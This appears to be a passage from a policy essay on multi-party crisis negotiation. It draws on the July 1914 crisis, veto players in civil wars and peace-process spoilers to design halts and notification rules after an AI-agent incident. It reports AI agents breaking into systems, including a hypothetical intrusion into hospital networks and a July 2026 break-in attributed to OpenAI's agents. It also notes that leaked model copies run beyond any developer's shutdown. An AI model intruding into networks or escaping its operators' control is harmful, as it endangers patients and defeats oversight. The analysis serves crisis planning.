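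A plan that every party would accept can still fail if one party needs longer to decide than another will wait before using force. Suppose states A and B need 12 and 20 hours to decide on a halt, and neither will use force for 48 hours. They have time to agree. Now suppose state C joins. It can decide in 6 hours, but its generals will strike at hour 18 unless everyone has agreed by then. The plan fails because B needs until hour 20 to decide.

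A plan that calms one rival may alarm someone else. If A promises B that it will not retaliate for 48 hours, A's ally C may fear that A would stand aside while B attacked C. C might then put its forces on alert, which would give B a new reason to worry.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. *July Crisis 1914* (Mombauer, 2018) describes how Austria-Hungary's leaders decided to use the murder as grounds for war with Serbia. On 5 July they obtained a German promise of support even if Russia joined in. On 23 July they gave Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit, worded so that Serbia would refuse it and timed for just after the French president had left Russia by ship. Serbia accepted almost all the demands, but Austria-Hungary still declared war on 28 July.

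The armies had prepared for particular wars. Russia's planners had prepared to mobilise, or call up and deploy their reservists, against Germany and Austria-Hungary together. Mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would have disrupted the larger plan if Germany then joined the war. In 1913, German planners had stopped updating their plan for a war mainly in the east. Their remaining plan sent most of the army through Belgium to defeat France before Russia was ready. Russian military preparations aimed at Austria-Hungary therefore left Germany less time to carry out this plan, under which it would respond to Russia by attacking France.

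In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg traces how this worked in July 1914. On 24 and 25 July Russian ministers approved secret preparations for mobilisation. German intelligence noticed, and on 28 July the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that the military position was getting worse every day. When Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned on 29 July that Russia was mobilising against Austria-Hungary, he began to press Vienna to negotiate.

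The alliances connected these plans, but mostly not through their legal terms. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, points out that Germany's treaty did not oblige it to help an Austria-Hungary that had attacked first. Italy, also in the alliance, stayed neutral for that reason. Only the treaty between France and Russia was unambiguous. It required both to mobilise if a member of the opposing alliance did, which made escalation automatic.

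### The "Halt in Belgrade"

On the morning of 28 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, read Serbia's reply and concluded that there was no longer any reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital just across the border, and stay there until Serbia kept its promises. The plan, which became known as the "Halt in Belgrade", had a holding action and a rough termination condition. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, soon suggested something similar.

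Austria-Hungary declared war before the proposal reached Vienna, partly to forestall mediation. Bethmann sent the proposal on late that evening and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back. The Austro-Hungarian army also couldn't carry out the proposal quickly, because it would not be ready to invade until about 12 August and planned to attack mainly from the west, not through Belgrade. Russia would have had to accept foreign troops in the capital of Serbia, which it had decided to support.

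At about three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann finally demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. Later that day, Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise against Russia. Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin. Germany was in effect at least two parties to the crisis. Russia ordered general mobilisation that afternoon, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

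A holding action is poor if it begins with an advance. The Austro-Hungarians would have lost little on the Serbian front by stopping where they stood, since they could not invade for two weeks in any case. In an AI crisis, the equivalent mistake would be to let state B break into a data centre in state A before it pauses.

Nobody had settled terms beforehand either. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to what a settlement might contain, especially how Austria-Hungary could get satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereignty. Terms drafted in advance might have given Bethmann something more definite to press on Austria-Hungary. But even good terms would have been no use to most of the ministers in Vienna. Mombauer reports that at a meeting on 7 July, all but one of them thought a purely diplomatic success would be worthless, even if it humiliated Serbia.

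### How far the timetables caused the war

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". If he was right, a plan to pause mobilisation might have prevented it.

Herwig calls the timetable argument "specious". In his account, a group of perhaps five to ten people in each capital chose war after weighing the options, and the generals' demands had no effect until the politicians had decided. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, for example, had urged war for years and always been refused. Herwig accepts that delay was harmful once war seemed likely. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his government on 31 July that each day's delay in mobilising would lose France 15 to 20 kilometres of territory.

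Trachtenberg thinks it largely correct that Russia's general mobilisation cut off negotiations that might have succeeded. But he adds that Germany became interested in negotiating only because Russia's military measures showed that it was not bluffing. Those same measures left no time to reach a settlement. Dale Copeland, a political scientist who replied to him, considers the order of the mobilisations a distraction, because German leaders preferred a continental war to any settlement while they could still defeat Russia. Mombauer also concludes that some leaders did not want to prevent a war. The political scientist Jack Levy takes a middle position, arguing that leaders had little room to manoeuvre and that it shrank as the crisis went on.

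Historians have argued about this for more than a century, and 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as short-lived. The timetables seem to explain fairly well why a war in the Balkans spread across Europe within a week, but not why Vienna wanted that war. An agreed pause could have given Grey and Bethmann a few more days, which might have been enough if Berlin had been willing to threaten to abandon its ally. It would have helped much less if Copeland is right about what German leaders wanted.

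### Civil wars with many parties

July 1914 is a single case, but there are many civil wars, and they differ in how many parties can keep the fighting going. Cunningham (2006) collected monthly data on the parties to every civil war that began after the Second World War, and counted the "veto players", meaning those able to block an end to the war until they are satisfied. Not every armed group is a veto player.

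He found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of a civil war. A war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two. He suggests that wars with more veto players last longer because fewer agreements are acceptable to all of them, each party must guess the strength of more opponents, alliances shift during the talks, and a party may hold out for a better deal after the others have signed.

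In *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, which covers more than 200 wars, Cunningham also finds that peace is shorter after wars with more veto players. Part of the reason may be that with more parties, it is more likely that at least one will abandon the agreement. If each party has an independent 5 percent chance of abandoning an agreement in any year, the chance that all of them keep it for five years is 60 percent with two parties and 28 percent with five.

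Cunningham's finding is a correlation. More parties may prolong a war, but a long war also gives rebel groups time to split into more parties. His monthly data help separate the two because they record who was fighting at each point. Even so, a weak government could both attract more rebels and take longer to defeat them. Civil wars also last for years, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about a crisis that lasts two days. The reasons behind the effect seem more likely to carry over.

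Leaving a party out of negotiations can make an agreement easier to reach but also much easier to wreck. Cunningham compares Rwanda, where two combatants began talks early and signed an agreement in 1993, with Burundi, where negotiations among many parties took a decade. By his measure, Rwanda had the easier negotiation. Within a year of the agreement, Hutu extremists who rejected it had begun a genocide that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

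### Spoilers

The extremists in Rwanda are a standard example of spoilers, which *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) defines as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Stedman later noted that leaders who sign a peace agreement put themselves at risk, whether from the enemy, parties left out of the deal, or their own followers.

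He distinguishes spoilers by what they want. Some have limited aims, such as recognition or safety, and concessions may satisfy them. Others want as much as they can get at an acceptable risk, so concessions alone encourage them. A few want everything, and no offer will satisfy them. These types are hard to tell apart, because a leader who wants everything has good reason to sound as if he only wants safety.

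Stedman examined five spoilers in four countries and concludes that the crucial difference between those who succeeded and those who failed was what outside powers did as guardians of the peace. In Mozambique, the rebel movement Renamo received money and help to become a political party, and it stopped fighting. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge boycotted the 1993 election, and the United Nations held it without them. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi lost an election in 1992 and went back to war, with little outside force to stop him. Stedman estimates that about 300,000 people died.

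Five cases are too few to show how often each response works, and outside powers may have made more effort where success looked likely. The word "spoiler" can also mislead, because mediators tend to apply it to whoever rejects their plan. A small state that refuses to let foreign engineers copy its hospitals' records, for example, may be protecting its patients. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Peace Building and Spoilers*, argue that an imposed or badly designed peace process can encourage spoiling, and that a process can succeed despite spoilers.

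### When nobody knows whose agent it is

An AI incident can involve several parties before a second government hears about it. In the hypothetical hospital case, the company held the agent's logs, a data centre housed its machines, and a supplier in state B owned the stolen password. Any of them might refuse to hand over records for fear of being sued. Even if the two governments agreed to read the logs together, the company's lawyers could block the review.

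Governments can remove some of these vetoes beforehand. If A's law already requires the company to preserve its logs and hand them over, the company's consent no longer matters much. In the earlier arithmetic, removing three private companies from a group of five raises the chance of agreement from 33 to 64 percent. But A's law applies only within A's borders, so a third country that hosts a data centre would need a similar law.

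No such law helps if nobody knows who has the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and thieves may copy the weights of other models. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and the developer cannot switch it off. A's government might shut down everything within its reach and still be unable to stop the intrusions into B.

Suppose B's ministers think there is a 10 percent chance that A is secretly breaking an agreed halt, in which case intrusions will certainly continue. If only A could be responsible, further intrusions prove that A is cheating. But if there is also a 50 percent chance that somebody else would carry on with a copy even if A kept its word, further intrusions raise the chance that A is cheating only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 percent. Under the plan, continued intrusions alone should therefore not end the halt. Because a dishonest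 government could use this rule to blame others for its own intrusions, B also needs access to A's logs.

Identifying the author can easily take longer than the halt lasts. In July 2026, four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. If investigators have a one in three chance of finding the author each day, they will succeed within 48 hours only 56 percent of the time, and within four days 80 percent of the time. This is another reason to extend a 48-hour halt automatically unless somebody gives notice.

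| Part of the plan | Who must cooperate | If the author is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The government that sends it | Still works |
| Short halt on retaliation | The governments that might use force | Works for a few days |
| Preserving evidence | Companies that hold records | Works where the law already requires it |
| Blame | Everyone with relevant records | Has to wait |
| Compensation | Everyone who might have to pay | Has to wait |
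| Terms for future AI systems | All the governments affected | Has to wait |

Notification still works with more than two parties because it needs nobody else's consent. An official can tell four governments at once that an unidentified agent is entering hospital networks, and admit that she doesn't know who is running it. A short halt still works because the governments that could retaliate usually control their own forces, and because they can agree to wait without agreeing about what happened. Both are also easy to correct, since the governments that halted will have lost only a couple of days if a criminal gang turns out to be running the agent.

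Blame is much harder to agree on, because several parties may share it and each holds evidence that could clear it or shift the fault to another. Compensation depends on blame and can take years to settle, even between two governments. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Nobody doubted whose satellite it was, and a 1972 treaty made the country that launched a satellite liable for damage on the ground. The two governments still did not settle until April 1981, when the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. With an AI agent, the developer, the customer who gave it instructions and the firm that left a password exposed could each argue that one of the others should pay. It would be foolish to make the end of a halt depend on resolving that dispute.

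### Fewer signatures

Governments could replace a single agreement among five parties with separate agreements between each of the ten pairs. If each party accepts with probability 0.8, an average of 6.4 pairs will agree, and one party's refusal doesn't affect the pairs that don't include it. This is clearly better for notification, since even one working line of communication is useful.

But agreements between pairs can contradict each other. A might promise B that it will wait 48 hours before using force, and promise its ally C that it will come to C's aid at once. If B and C then clash, A must break one of its promises. France's alliance with Russia and Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary were agreements between pairs, and both made it harder for their members to wait. A government that signs a halt should therefore show the text to its allies and write into its alliance agreements what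 happens if they conflict with the halt. It might limit itself to defensive help until the halt ends.

Another remedy is to name a mediator before a crisis. According to *The First World War*, a history of Austria-Hungary's war, Grey proposed that Britain, Germany, France and Italy jointly resolve the dispute with Serbia, but none of the powers responded positively on 24 July. Three of the four were allied with one of the disputing powers, and Britain was close to Russia. Governments that choose a mediator in advance can look for one with less at stake, and they don't waste the first days of a crisis arguing over the choice.

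A mediator cannot make unwilling parties negotiate. Two of Africa's most respected statesmen, Julius Nyerere and then Nelson Mandela, mediated Burundi's talks, yet fighting continued for years after the main agreement in 2000. But the plan can make talks easier to start. If the mediator calls every party at a set time after the first alert, nobody has to look weak by asking for talks. The mediator should be able to arrange meetings and pass on messages, but not to approve the result, because that would add another veto. A company might also give a trusted mediator information that it would hesitate to give a foreign government.

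The remaining remedy is to write terms that bind only those who sign. The American-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 instead made peace depend on Israel, which had not signed. If such an agreement takes effect once any three of five parties accept it, and each accepts independently with probability 0.8, it takes effect 94 percent of the time. The United Nations similarly went ahead in Cambodia without the Khmer Rouge.

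The 94 percent figure does not account for which parties stay out, and one missing party may matter more than the other four. Three governments that promise to warn each other benefit whatever the rest do, but promising not to retaliate is riskier if a fourth is the likely attacker. Each signatory should therefore promise only what it can control, such as stopping agents run from its own territory and not using its forces against the other signatories. It should remain free to defend itself against everyone else.
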